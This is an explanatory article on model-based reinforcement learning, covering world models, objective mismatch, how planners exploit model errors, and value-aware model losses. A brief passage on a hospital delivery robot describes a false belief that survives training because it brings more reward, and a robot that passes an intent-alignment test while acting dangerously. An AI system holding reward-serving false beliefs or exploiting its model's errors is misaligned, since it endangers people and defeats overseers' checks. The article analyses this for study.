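# Goal-shaped world models in model-based reinforcement learning

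## How an agent learns a model of its world and plans with it

Model-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to earn reward by learning a model of its environment and then planning, or training itself, inside that model. The world model ("model" for short) predicts what follows from the agent's actions. Designers can train it to predict the world accurately or to produce plans that earn reward. These aims overlap, since an agent with very inaccurate predictions seldom earns much, but they can favor different models. Which aim should designers choose, and does the choice affect whether the agent serves its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it should act?

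People use the term "world model" to mean different things. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, distinguish a broad sense, which covers anything that predicts or generates future states of the world, from a narrow sense, in which the agent must also be able to use the model to predict what would happen if it took a given action and how good that would be. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may score a model by the visual fidelity of its frames, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. Reinforcement learning needs the narrow kind. For example, realistic video of a corridor doesn't help a robot unless the video changes correctly when the robot turns left.

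### States, rewards and values

Suppose a robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. Its *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how much charge it has and whether it is carrying a parcel. Its *actions* are the things it can do, such as rolling forward, calling the lift or docking at the charger. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number its designers use to indicate what they want, such as +10 for a delivery and −1 for every minute that passes. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

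By the next reward alone, rolling towards the lift is no better than standing still, since either costs a minute. So the agent aims at the *return*, the total reward it collects, with later reward counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 10 now is worth 9 if it is one step ahead and about 3.5 if it is ten steps ahead. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the work never ends, and it makes the robot prefer earlier deliveries. The *value function* $v_\pi$ of a policy π gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows π. The robot earns no reward for reaching the lift lobby, but the lobby has a high value because it leads to deliveries.

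Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Real sensors show only part of the state (a closed door hides whatever is behind it), so the agent also has to infer the rest.

Neighbouring states constrain one another's values, and that gives a way to compute them. The tool is the *Bellman update*, one step of recomputing a state's value from the next reward and the values of the states that may follow. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an expectation. For a finite set of states and actions it comes to

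$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

Here $v$ is the current estimate of the values, which may be poor, and the left-hand side is the new estimate for state $s$. The policy takes action $a$ in that state with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The expected reward is $r(s,a)$, and the environment then moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$.

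Suppose the robot is in the lobby and its policy is to try the lift. Each try takes a minute and gives a reward of −1. With probability 0.8 the robot reaches the upper floor, whose estimated value is 10. With probability 0.2 the lift is full and the robot stays in the lobby, whose estimated value is 5. The update changes the lobby's value to −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 7.1. A second update, with 7.1 in place of 5, gives 7.48, and if the upper floor's value stays at 10, the estimate settles at about 7.56. Repeating the update over all states converges to the true $v_\pi$ from any starting guess. To improve the policy rather than just evaluate it, the agent replaces the average over actions with a maximum.

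All this takes $p$ and $r$ for granted, and the robot knows neither when it arrives at the hospital.

### The loop: collect, fit, plan, act

Methods differ in how they handle the missing quantities. A *model-free* agent samples the expectation in the Bellman update by acting and adjusting its values slightly towards what happened, without ever estimating $p$. A model-based agent learns approximations of $p$ and $r$ and uses those in the update instead. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) summarises the standard model-based procedure as a loop: interact with the environment and store the data, update the model, update the policy, and repeat.

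The data are transitions, records of the form (state, action, reward, next state). To fit the model, the usual choice is *maximum likelihood*, which means picking the parameters θ under which the recorded transitions come out as probable as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{p}_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The hat marks the learned approximation. If the robot has tried the lift 50 times and got on 40 times, the relevant part of the sum is 40 log q + 10 log(1 − q), where q is the model's probability of getting on, and it peaks at q = 0.8. A large neural network is fitted the same way, but with millions of parameters instead of one. Four successes in five tries would also give 0.8, but with much less evidence, so some methods keep a probability distribution over the parameters and plan with that. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents this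 approach alongside the single estimate.

The formula does not include reward. Designers usually fit the reward function separately, by ordinary regression, or assume they know it. A mistake about the lift therefore counts no more in fitting the transition model than an equally improbable mistake about a flickering lamp.

An agent can plan with its model at decision time or in the background, a standard division that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) follows. At decision time, the planner (the procedure that uses the model to choose actions) simulates many candidate action sequences from the current state, scores each by its predicted return, carries out only the first action of the best one, and then plans again. Background planning uses the model to generate training data. In Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed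 in 1990, the agent draws simulated transitions from the model and trains its value function and policy on them as if they were samples from the environment, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it. The agent does this computation during training and afterwards acts without planning. A decision-time planner can adapt immediately when its goal changes, but it is exposed to the model's errors at every step.

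Finally, the agent acts, and its improved policy takes it to places it has not been before, which yields new data. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this loop with system identification, in which engineers collect data across the whole range of a system's behaviour before fitting a model. A reinforcement learner's data are instead concentrated along the routes it takes towards its goal, and much of the environment stays unexplored.

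Why should fitting for accuracy produce good decisions at all? The formal justification is a result that researchers call the simulation lemma. In the version that Wei and colleagues give, adapted to the notation above,

$$|J_{\hat{p}}(\pi) - J_p(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{m}} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

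The left side is the gap between the return that policy π earns inside the model and the return it earns in the world. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, $\epsilon_m$ bounds the model's average error on the states and actions that the data-gathering policy visited, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far π departs from that policy. So predicted returns are trustworthy if the model is accurate where the data came from and the new policy stays close to the old one. The guarantee is weak, though, because at γ = 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies both terms by 10,000, so the bound is useful only when both errors are tiny. In practice, improving the model's fit often fails to raise the return, a problem that Lambert and colleagues named objective mismatch.

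### What a model buys

A model is useful mainly because it lets an agent learn from less experience. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports a maze problem in which Q-learning, a classic model-free method, took 531,000 steps to find an optimal policy, while the model-based method Dyna took 62,000. Dyna needed more computation, making about 3,055,000 value updates to Q-learning's 531,000. The extra computation is usually worthwhile for a robot whose steps take minutes and whose collisions cost money.

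Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, tested agents in a smaller maze. Each agent had 3,000 steps, and after the first 1,000 the only gap in a wall moved to the wall's other end without warning. Averaged over thirty runs, a Dyna agent making 50 simulated updates per real step reached the goal 52 times, compared with 3.5 for Q-learning. But 42 of those 52 came in the first 1,000 steps, before the move made its model outdated. An agent that had to learn a small neural network as its model reached the goal only 4 times, because the network needed more data than 3,000 steps supplied. These toy mazes have no randomness in their transitions, which favors the simple table that Dyna used as a model. Still, they show that simulated experience helps when the agent learns a good enough model early enough to plan with it.

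### What "goal-shaped" covers

Yu and colleagues argue that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that a model of finite capacity cannot be globally accurate anyway. Grimm and colleagues conclude that designers should allocate a model's limited capacity according to how the model will be used. The broad term *goal-shaped* describes models whose training signal depends on reward, value or the policy, so that designers fit them for use and not only for accuracy.

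The mildest methods still train the model to predict next states and change only how its errors are weighted. Lambert and colleagues tried this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They gave full weight to transitions on an expert's trajectory and exponentially less weight to those farther from it. The agent learned the task from less data, but the method assumes someone already knows what a good trajectory looks like. Value-aware methods go a little further and weight each error by how much it changes the agent's value estimates.

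Dreamer, a line of agents that Rawat places on the accuracy side, compresses its observations into a compact internal code and predicts how that code will evolve. It is trained to reconstruct the observations and predict the rewards, treating reward as one more recorded quantity to get right. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control tasks such as simulated walking and grasping, drops the reconstruction. Its model is trained to predict its own next code, the reward and the value, so the code doesn't have to contain enough information to recover the scene. MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, also drops the requirement that the predicted code match the code of the next observation. Its model is trained only to predict reward, value and policy, and its internal states can take any form that gets those right.

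Wei and colleagues sorted 46 papers on the subject into four families. In one of these, differentiable planning, designers train the policy and the model together towards a single objective. When that objective is the return itself, the model is not trained to match any prediction target.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

All of these models differ from the world. A model can omit things or represent them incorrectly, and these two kinds of difference are easy to confuse.

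*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compression of the world's state transitions under finite computing resources. The compression is lossy, so every model leaves things out. Leaving out the colour of the walls does a delivery robot no harm, but a model that predicts the lift always has room is wrong. Whether this error does harm depends on the alternatives. If the model sets the probability that the lift has room to 1 instead of the true 0.8, the lobby's value under the lift policy comes out at 8 instead of 7.56. The robot is still right to take the lift if the ramp is worth 6, but if the ramp is worth 7.8, the error makes it take the lift when the ramp is better.

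The distinction between a coarse model and a false one is less clear than the wall-colour case suggests. Suppose the robot tried the lift 50 times, succeeding in 11 of 20 tries during visiting hours and 29 of 30 at other times. A model with no variable for the time of day predicts a success rate of 0.8 throughout, which is too high for visiting hours (0.55) and too low for the rest of the day (0.97). The model is coarse rather than false in the sense that it is right about how often the robot gets on overall, which is the only question it can represent. But it stays right only while the robot keeps the same timetable. If the policy shifts towards visiting hours, the overall success rate drops below 0.8 and the model's prediction becomes false.

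A model can also end up false without any goal-shaping. Rawat describes a result from economics about agents whose possible models are all false. Such an agent can settle on the model that best fits the data its own policy generates, act optimally according to that model, and never encounter the evidence that would correct it. A robot that found the ramp blocked in its first week and has avoided it since may be in roughly this position.

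The source of a false prediction matters when judging whether the robot is on its principal's side. Suppose the hospital tests whether the robot does what is best for the hospital according to the robot's own model. This is close to what many people mean by intent alignment, the property that an agent is trying to do what its principal wants. The robot passes even if it drives down a busy ward corridor at full speed at noon, as long as its model predicted that the corridor would be empty. The robot may have made an honest mistake because the corridor was empty on every earlier trip. Or the prediction may have survived training because it led to quicker deliveries and so to more reward. The robot passes the hospital's test in both cases.

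## Why a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

A model-based agent solves two optimisation problems in turn. Side by side, in the form that Lambert and colleagues use, they are

$$\text{Training:}\;\; \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{p}_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Control:}\;\; \arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}_{\hat{p}_\theta} \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)$$

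The training problem is the maximum-likelihood fit described earlier, which ignores reward. The control problem is to choose the next actions by their expected reward inside the model, taking the fitted parameters θ as given. Designers, however, judge the agent by the return it collects in the world. *Objective mismatch* is the gap between training the model for prediction and judging the agent on return.

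A variation on the hospital robot example shows how a more accurate model can lead to a worse decision. On each visit to the lobby, the model predicts whether the lift has room (true probability 0.8) and whether a lamp is on (true probability 0.9). Model A has the correct probability for the lamp but 0.9 for the lift, while model B has the correct probability for the lift but 0.5 for the lamp. Average log-likelihood per visit is 0.04 below the truth for A and 0.37 below it for B, so maximum likelihood selects A. But model A gives the lobby a value of 7.80 under the lift policy, and the true value is 7.56. If the ramp is worth 7.7, a robot with model A takes the lift and a robot with model B correctly takes the ramp.

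A model that was right about both would have a higher likelihood than either of the two models, and the robot would plan correctly with it. So the mismatch does harm only when something prevents the model from being fully accurate.

### What keeps the model from the truth

One obstacle is limited capacity. Wei and colleagues note that in a complex environment the model's error may stay above zero however much data the agent collects, because the network is too small or its form cannot represent the true dynamics. The training objective then determines which errors remain. A 2024 overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a model that predicts images. Background pixels vastly outnumber those of a small moving object, so a small network can reduce its squared error more by predicting the background accurately. For a delivery robot, the object might be a trolley crossing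 the corridor.

Agents also gather their data from a narrow range of states. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, compares such an agent to a commuter who always takes one route to work and whose mental map covers only that route, so the map is no help when a road on it closes. When Lambert and colleagues trained models of the cart-pole task only on data gathered by the agent's own controller, the error on data from the whole state space grew rapidly. The simulation lemma is useful only near the policy that gathered the data, and Wei and colleagues note that staying near that policy conflicts with the goal of learning to improve on it quickly.

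Errors also compound. Designers usually train the model to predict one step from a real state, but the planner uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 50-step prediction is right throughout only about 61% of the time. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes another form of this problem in models that encode an image, predict the next code and decode it into a picture. The later stages amplify any error in the encoding.

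Greater accuracy can therefore help or hurt depending on how far ahead the agent plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three saved versions of LeWorldModel, a model that predicts in a compressed code, on a task where the agent moves between two rooms. The study measured one-step error relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves. With the goal 25 steps away, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as the error fell from 0.829 to 0.410 to 0.116. With a more distant goal, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions, and the most accurate version did worst of the three. Three versions on one task can't establish a general pattern, but they show that it is unsafe to choose a model for long plans by its one-step error alone.

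### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

The planner makes all of these errors more harmful. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models with preference data, defines *model exploitation* as what happens when a policy optimised inside an imperfect model finds transitions the model misestimates and uses them to get high returns that don't carry over to the environment.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated return is enough to make a planner overestimate what it will get. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be too high by about 3.2 on average. With only ten plans, it will be too high by about 1.5. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from how many plans the planner compares.

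*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a related result, that a planner's shortfall is limited by the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, the plan that looks best can be worse than the best plan by at most 2Δ, since its own cost may be underestimated by Δ and the best plan's overestimated by Δ. This limit doesn't depend on the average error on held-out data, which can be tiny even when Δ is large, because held-out data resemble what the agent has already seen and a plan may lead to unfamiliar states.

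One defence is to keep simulated plans where the model has data. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) does this by limiting the size of each planned action to a set number of standard deviations of the demonstrated actions. However, a series of ordinary actions can still lead to states where the model has little data.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) formally examines whether designers can avoid exploitation by making the model good enough. It defines a model as exploitable if some policy π earns more than another policy π′ in the world but less in the model. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that any model that ranks policies differently from the world is exploitable on every policy set that contains an open region, that is, all sufficiently small variations of some policy.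 The result excludes the degenerate case where all policies earn the same. The proof looks for a small policy change that raises the return in the model and lowers it in the world. If no such change exists anywhere, the model and the world must rank all policies identically. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the theorem applies to those too.

This sounds worse than it is, since the definition counts a wrong ranking however small the difference in return. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also define a graded version, in which the model and the world must each prefer their own favourite by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's worst error, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world assign to any event after a single action. No such disagreement can occur as long as

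$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. When ε = 1, the maximum reward for one step, the right side is 1 + 1/√δ. A model with a worst error δ of 0.01 is then safe for 11 steps, and 101 steps would require a δ of 0.0001. The bound is tight, so δ alone can't justify a longer horizon, though many models will do better than the worst case.

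### Likelihood and reward in 3,400 models

Lambert and colleagues, who named the problem, measured it on two simulated tasks, cart-pole and half-cheetah, in which a flat two-legged robot has to run. They trained 1,000 cart-pole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models with PETS, an agent that plans at decision time. For each model, they recorded the average reward over ten trials. They also recorded its log-likelihood on expert trajectories, data PETS had gathered while learning, and transitions spread across the whole state space.

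On expert data, agents tended to earn more reward when their models had higher likelihood. This trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on the broadest datasets. This is partly unsurprising, because model errors in states that a good controller never visits shouldn't reduce its reward. But it means that a designer who tests a model on broad data, hoping for accuracy everywhere, learns little about how well the agent will perform.

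Lambert and colleagues also tracked cart-pole models during training, rerunning the controller after each pass through the data. For their probabilistic models, reward peaked at a very different point in training from the lowest validation error. Reward later declined while validation error was still slowly falling.

In one experiment, they attacked a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 (their expert data scored above 179). They used an evolutionary search to change only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, so that the reward would fall, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. The controls planned with the original and altered models looked alike except around one time step, where a small change in the predictions altered the outcome.

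The attack proves that models with nearly the same likelihood can lead to very different rewards. Because it deliberately searches for bad models, it can't show how often ordinary training produces them. The weak correlations across thousands of ordinarily trained models are better evidence on that question, though both tasks are simple by current standards.

### Where the errors fall

These experiments don't show which errors make decisions worse. To study this, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small world where they could control which errors occurred. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the decision: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six, two colour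 bits and the coordinates of two distractor objects, affect neither the reward nor anything that leads to it.

Wang and colleagues define *decision-relevant prediction error* as a weighted squared error over H = 10 predicted steps:

$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ is the predicted value of the j-th number and $s_{t,j}$ is the true value. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and are zero for the six irrelevant numbers. Equal weights on all twelve numbers give the total error.

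The experiment tested 55 models. Forty-eight used the true dynamics with added random noise, combining eight noise levels on the relevant numbers with six on the irrelevant ones. The other seven were neural networks trained on data. Across all 55, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that a larger error always went with less success. Among the 48 noise models, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

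| Model | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics, no added noise | 0.020 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |
| Network trained on all twelve numbers | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Network trained on relevant numbers only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

The second and third models differ by less than 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success. Even the true dynamics have some error, because one distractor moves unpredictably. Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm because the planner rounds positions to the nearest grid cell, but success fell sharply once the noise often pushed a position into the wrong cell. Deeper search made noise in the relevant numbers more harmful, while noise in the irrelevant ones remained harmless.

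Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is true by construction, since the planner uses only the relevant numbers and errors in the others can't affect it. The experiment shows how large the effect is and how poorly the usual score ranks the models. The result also depends on including the noise models. Among the seven learned networks, both measures correlated with success at +0.43, when the correlation should be negative.

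The last row of the table shows one reason. The network trained on relevant numbers alone had the lowest relevant error of the learned models, yet it almost always failed, because its predictions drifted away from the states it had trained on as the planner fed them back in. (Wang and colleagues tested the networks with a shallower search than the noise models.)

A low average error can also hide a large error on a rare event that plans depend on. Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. At a pickup, this network predicted 0.19 for "carrying", but the door opens in a simulated plan only if that value is above 0.5. Every plan that went through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent wandered in the first room and never reached the goal. Yet the network's average error on "carrying" was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080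 of a network that learned from balanced data and planned competently.

Which model errors matter depends on the task. Wang and colleagues added a second task to the same world, in which one of the colour bits determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard. They compared a model with noise on that bit to a model with the same noise on the other colour bit. Both succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. On the new task, the model with noise on the relevant bit fell to 82% while the other stayed at 97%, even though the model that fell had the lower total error (0.310 against 0.333). Because the two models tied on the original task, this is not strictly the reversal of rankings that Wang and colleagues describe.

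All of this assumes someone knows which numbers matter. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this by fitting a value function on a learned model and measuring how much the value changed when they altered each number. The estimate put 39–42% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and its weights for the relevant ones had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true weights. Error weighted this way had a correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error. Counting irrelevant numbers as relevant was especially harmful. Doing so with a single colour bit weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fit a model only where it matters, including designers who weight training errors by their effect on value.

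### When accuracy is enough

Fitting for accuracy makes sense in system identification. Lambert and colleagues note that this approach assumes full coverage, practically unlimited data and a model that holds globally. If the model class also contains the true dynamics, maximum likelihood converges to them. The model then doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy in some regions to gain it in others, and the planner has no model errors to compound or exploit. In the formula of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the safe horizon grows without limit as δ goes to zero.

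Reinforcement learners rarely meet these conditions, since they usually learn a model so that they can work with little data. But the conditions may be possible to meet in small problems. When Lambert and colleagues trained cart-pole models on data from the whole state space, the error on the controller's own data began to rise before the reward fell. They took this as an encouraging sign that designers could prevent the mismatch in simple tasks.

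Wei and colleagues report another defence of accuracy, which comes from Bayesian reinforcement learning. In theory, one-step transitions contain everything an agent needs to learn its model and choose its policy. But an ideal agent would keep a probability distribution over all the models that might be true and plan with the whole distribution, which is generally intractable. On this view, decisions suffer because the agent plans with a single best guess as if it were certain, and the remedy would be to handle uncertainty better while still fitting the model to the data.

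Even with an exact model, a planner must score plans properly to choose good ones. Many recent planners score a plan by the straight-line distance, in the model's compressed code, between its predicted end state and the goal. Sommer and Schilling prove that exact prediction doesn't determine these distances. Suppose one goal is 3 units away along one axis of the code and another is 4 units away along a second axis. Doubling the scale of the first axis puts the first goal 6 units away, which makes the second goal closer, but the stretched model predicts just as well once its dynamics are rescaled to match. In their two-room task, with the goal 100 steps away, the same planner succeeded 13% of the time using distance and 73% using a learned estimate of the steps remaining. With a different world model, the scoring method made little difference (52% and 49%).

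Low error in a compressed code can also be misleading, because training shapes the code as well as the predictions. *VPFlow* (2026) compares a model trained to predict value with one trained to match its own next code. The second model's code error was one to eight orders of magnitude lower, but it planned no better on any of four datasets. Success fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one dataset and from 79.2% to zero on another. The paper attributes the failure to collapse, in which different states receive nearly the same code. Such a code is easy to predict but useless for planning, so its low error is weak evidence that the model predicts the world accurately.

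### Judging a model by the decisions it must support

If the same error can be harmless for one task and disastrous for another, a single score for all purposes makes little sense. Yu and colleagues argue that developers should declare a *decision contract* and judge the model's fidelity against it. The contract specifies the tasks, the kinds of policy, the form of the actions, the planning horizon and the intended use. For the hospital robot, it might cover choosing routes between the pharmacy and six wards, up to ten minutes ahead, for policies that steer the wheels directly. The idea borrows from value equivalence, which holds between models that give the same value calculations for a chosen set of policies and functions.

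Yu and colleagues sort existing tests into eight levels. The lowest four cover the prediction itself, such as whether a video looks realistic or obeys physics. The fifth tests whether changing the action changes the prediction correctly, and a model can fail it while still producing convincing video. The remaining levels test whether the model predicts success and reward, whether it ranks policies correctly, and whether using it improves decisions.

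They then surveyed about forty works whose models were meant for decisions or for producing training data. Most relied on how well the model predicted recorded futures and on how well the final agent performed. Only about a dozen tested whether the model ranked policies correctly. Almost none reported what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap,

$$\text{XGap} = \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

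where $\hat{\pi}$ is a policy optimised inside the model, $\hat{J}$ its predicted return and $J$ its return in the world. A large positive gap means that the optimiser has found behaviour that looks good only to the model.

Two benchmarks suggest that a world model with better video quality isn't necessarily more useful. WorldArena compares sixteen measures of video quality with measures of usefulness, such as planning success, and finds that the two sets rank models differently. RoboWM-Bench finds that the quality of a generated video doesn't reliably predict whether a robot can carry out the actions it shows.

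Yu and colleagues accept that visual quality is the right target for a model that only has to make videos, and that it may track usefulness in some settings. They also don't treat final task success as a measure of the model alone, because it depends on the optimiser, the reward model and the data too. The better tests are expensive on real robots, so Yu and colleagues suggest, as a minimum, trying different actions from the same starting position, comparing three to five policies of clearly different strength, and checking whether the model's highest-scoring plans work. They concede that this is much weaker evidence than the full set of tests.

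Testing only a fixed list of policies would miss exploitation, since the planner can produce policies that aren't on the list. Yu and colleagues therefore also test policies optimised inside the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues start from a stricter standard, that a safe model must never reverse the true ranking of any two policies. Their theorem shows that, over a rich set of policies, a model can meet this standard only if its ranking matches the true one exactly, so in practice designers have to accept some tolerance or limit the horizon.

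A contract also covers only the tasks it specifies. A model with noise on the colour bit would pass a test for Wang and colleagues' original task, but on their second task it led the agent into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes.

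## Weighting prediction errors by their effect on value

Wang and colleagues could weight errors correctly because they had built the grid world and knew which numbers mattered. Value-aware model learning still trains the model to predict next states, but it weights the errors using the agent's own value function.

### From one Bellman update to a loss

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called it "an overkill" to fit a model by likelihood alone, since that ignores the decision problem. Their alternative starts from how a planner uses the model. In a Bellman update, the transition probabilities matter only through the expected value of the next state. If the reward is known, replacing $p$ with $\hat{p}$ changes the update for one state and action by

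$$\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'} \big[\,p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big]\, v(s')\Big|$$

The value-aware loss drops the constant γ, squares the rest and averages the result over the states and actions in the data. If the loss is zero everywhere, the planner makes the same update it would have made with the true probabilities, no matter how wrong the model is about anything else.

In the earlier hospital lobby example, suppose the estimated value is 10 for the upper floor and 5 for the lobby. Model A gives the lift a 0.9 chance of having room, so it predicts an expected next value of 9.5. The true expected value is 9.0, so A's squared error is 0.25. Model B is wrong only about the lamp, which doesn't affect the value, so its loss is zero. The value-aware loss therefore selects B, although maximum likelihood selected A.

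Likelihood does offer a guarantee about value, but a loose one. Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), sets it out in two steps:

$$\Big|\sum_{s'} (p - \hat{p})\,v\Big| \;\le\; \|p-\hat{p}\|_1\, \max|v| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p})}\;\max|v|$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the model's log-likelihood falls short of the true distribution's, and maximum likelihood minimises it on the data. The first step bounds the error as if all misplaced probability landed on the states where it does most harm. The second step is Pinsker's inequality. The bound is 3.0 for model A, whose real error is 0.5, and 8.6 for model B, whose real error is zero, so it ranks the two models in the wrong order. In Farahmand's more extreme example, every state has the same value, so the left side is zero for any model, while the right side can be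 arbitrarily large.

### An unknown value function

To compute the value-aware loss, the agent needs a value function, but it is still learning one. The 2017 method guards against the worst case in a chosen set $\mathcal{F}$ of value functions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\; \sup_{v \in \mathcal{F}} \Big|\sum_{s'} \big[\,p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big]\, v(s')\Big|^2$$

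The errors that count depend on which functions $\mathcal{F}$ contains. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that if $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance between states, the worst-case error equals the Wasserstein distance. This is the least average distance one must move the model's probability to turn it into the true distribution. But under an ordinary distance between states, some of these functions depend on the lamp, so errors about the lamp count again. Excluding them requires a distance that already reflects value, as in the version that *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The worst case is also hard to find when $\mathcal{F}$ contains neural networks, though it is manageable for linear functions.

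Farahmand's iterative version avoids the worst case by using the current estimate. Value iteration, the repeated Bellman update, turns an estimate $v_k$ into a better one, $v_{k+1}$. For that single step, the planner needs only a model that gives the right expected value of $v_k$. So the agent fits a model to the current estimate, updates the values with it, and then fits the model again:

$$\hat{p}_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\hat{p}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(v_k(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{p}(\cdot \mid s_i,a_i)}\, v_k(s')\Big)^2$$

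Farahmand proved that the fitted model's value error is at most the smallest that any model of its class could achieve, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. This is the guarantee one would want for a model too small to be accurate. The proof assumes independent data and a fixed value function, however, and he did not test the algorithm. (When the model is stochastic, minimising a sampled version of this loss can select the wrong model, as Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved.)

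In practice the iterative loss can be low even when the model predicts the wrong state, because many states share a value. The predicted state may be one the agent has never visited or could never reach, where the value function is untrained and its output is close to arbitrary. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this on a simulated pendulum, using a series of value functions saved while a separate agent learned the task. A small neural network trained with the iterative loss fitted the first value function well by predicting states outside the pendulum's reachable range, but its error grew rapidly once the value function changed. A linear model trained with the same loss stayed stable.

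### Replacing the value with its slope

The remedy in that paper is VaGraM, short for value-gradient weighted model loss. VaGraM evaluates the value function only at next states the agent has observed. Let $s'$ be the observed next state, $\hat{s}'$ the predicted one, $e_j = \hat{s}'_j - s'_j$ the error in the j-th number that describes the state, and $g_j$ the slope of the value function at $s'$ in that direction. If the prediction is close, a first-order expansion gives

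$$v(\hat{s}') \approx v(s') + \sum_j g_j e_j$$

When this goes into the squared value error, $v(s')$ cancels:

$$\big(v(\hat{s}') - v(s')\big)^2 \approx \Big(\sum_j g_j e_j\Big)^2$$

This still lets errors cancel one another. With two numbers, every prediction on a whole line through $s'$ has zero loss, including predictions so far away that the expansion no longer holds. So the method minimises an upper bound instead. For d numbers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

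$$\Big(\sum_j g_j e_j\Big)^2 \le d \sum_j g_j^2 e_j^2$$

VaGraM's loss adds up the sum on the right over the data. It is squared error with each term multiplied by the square of the value's slope.

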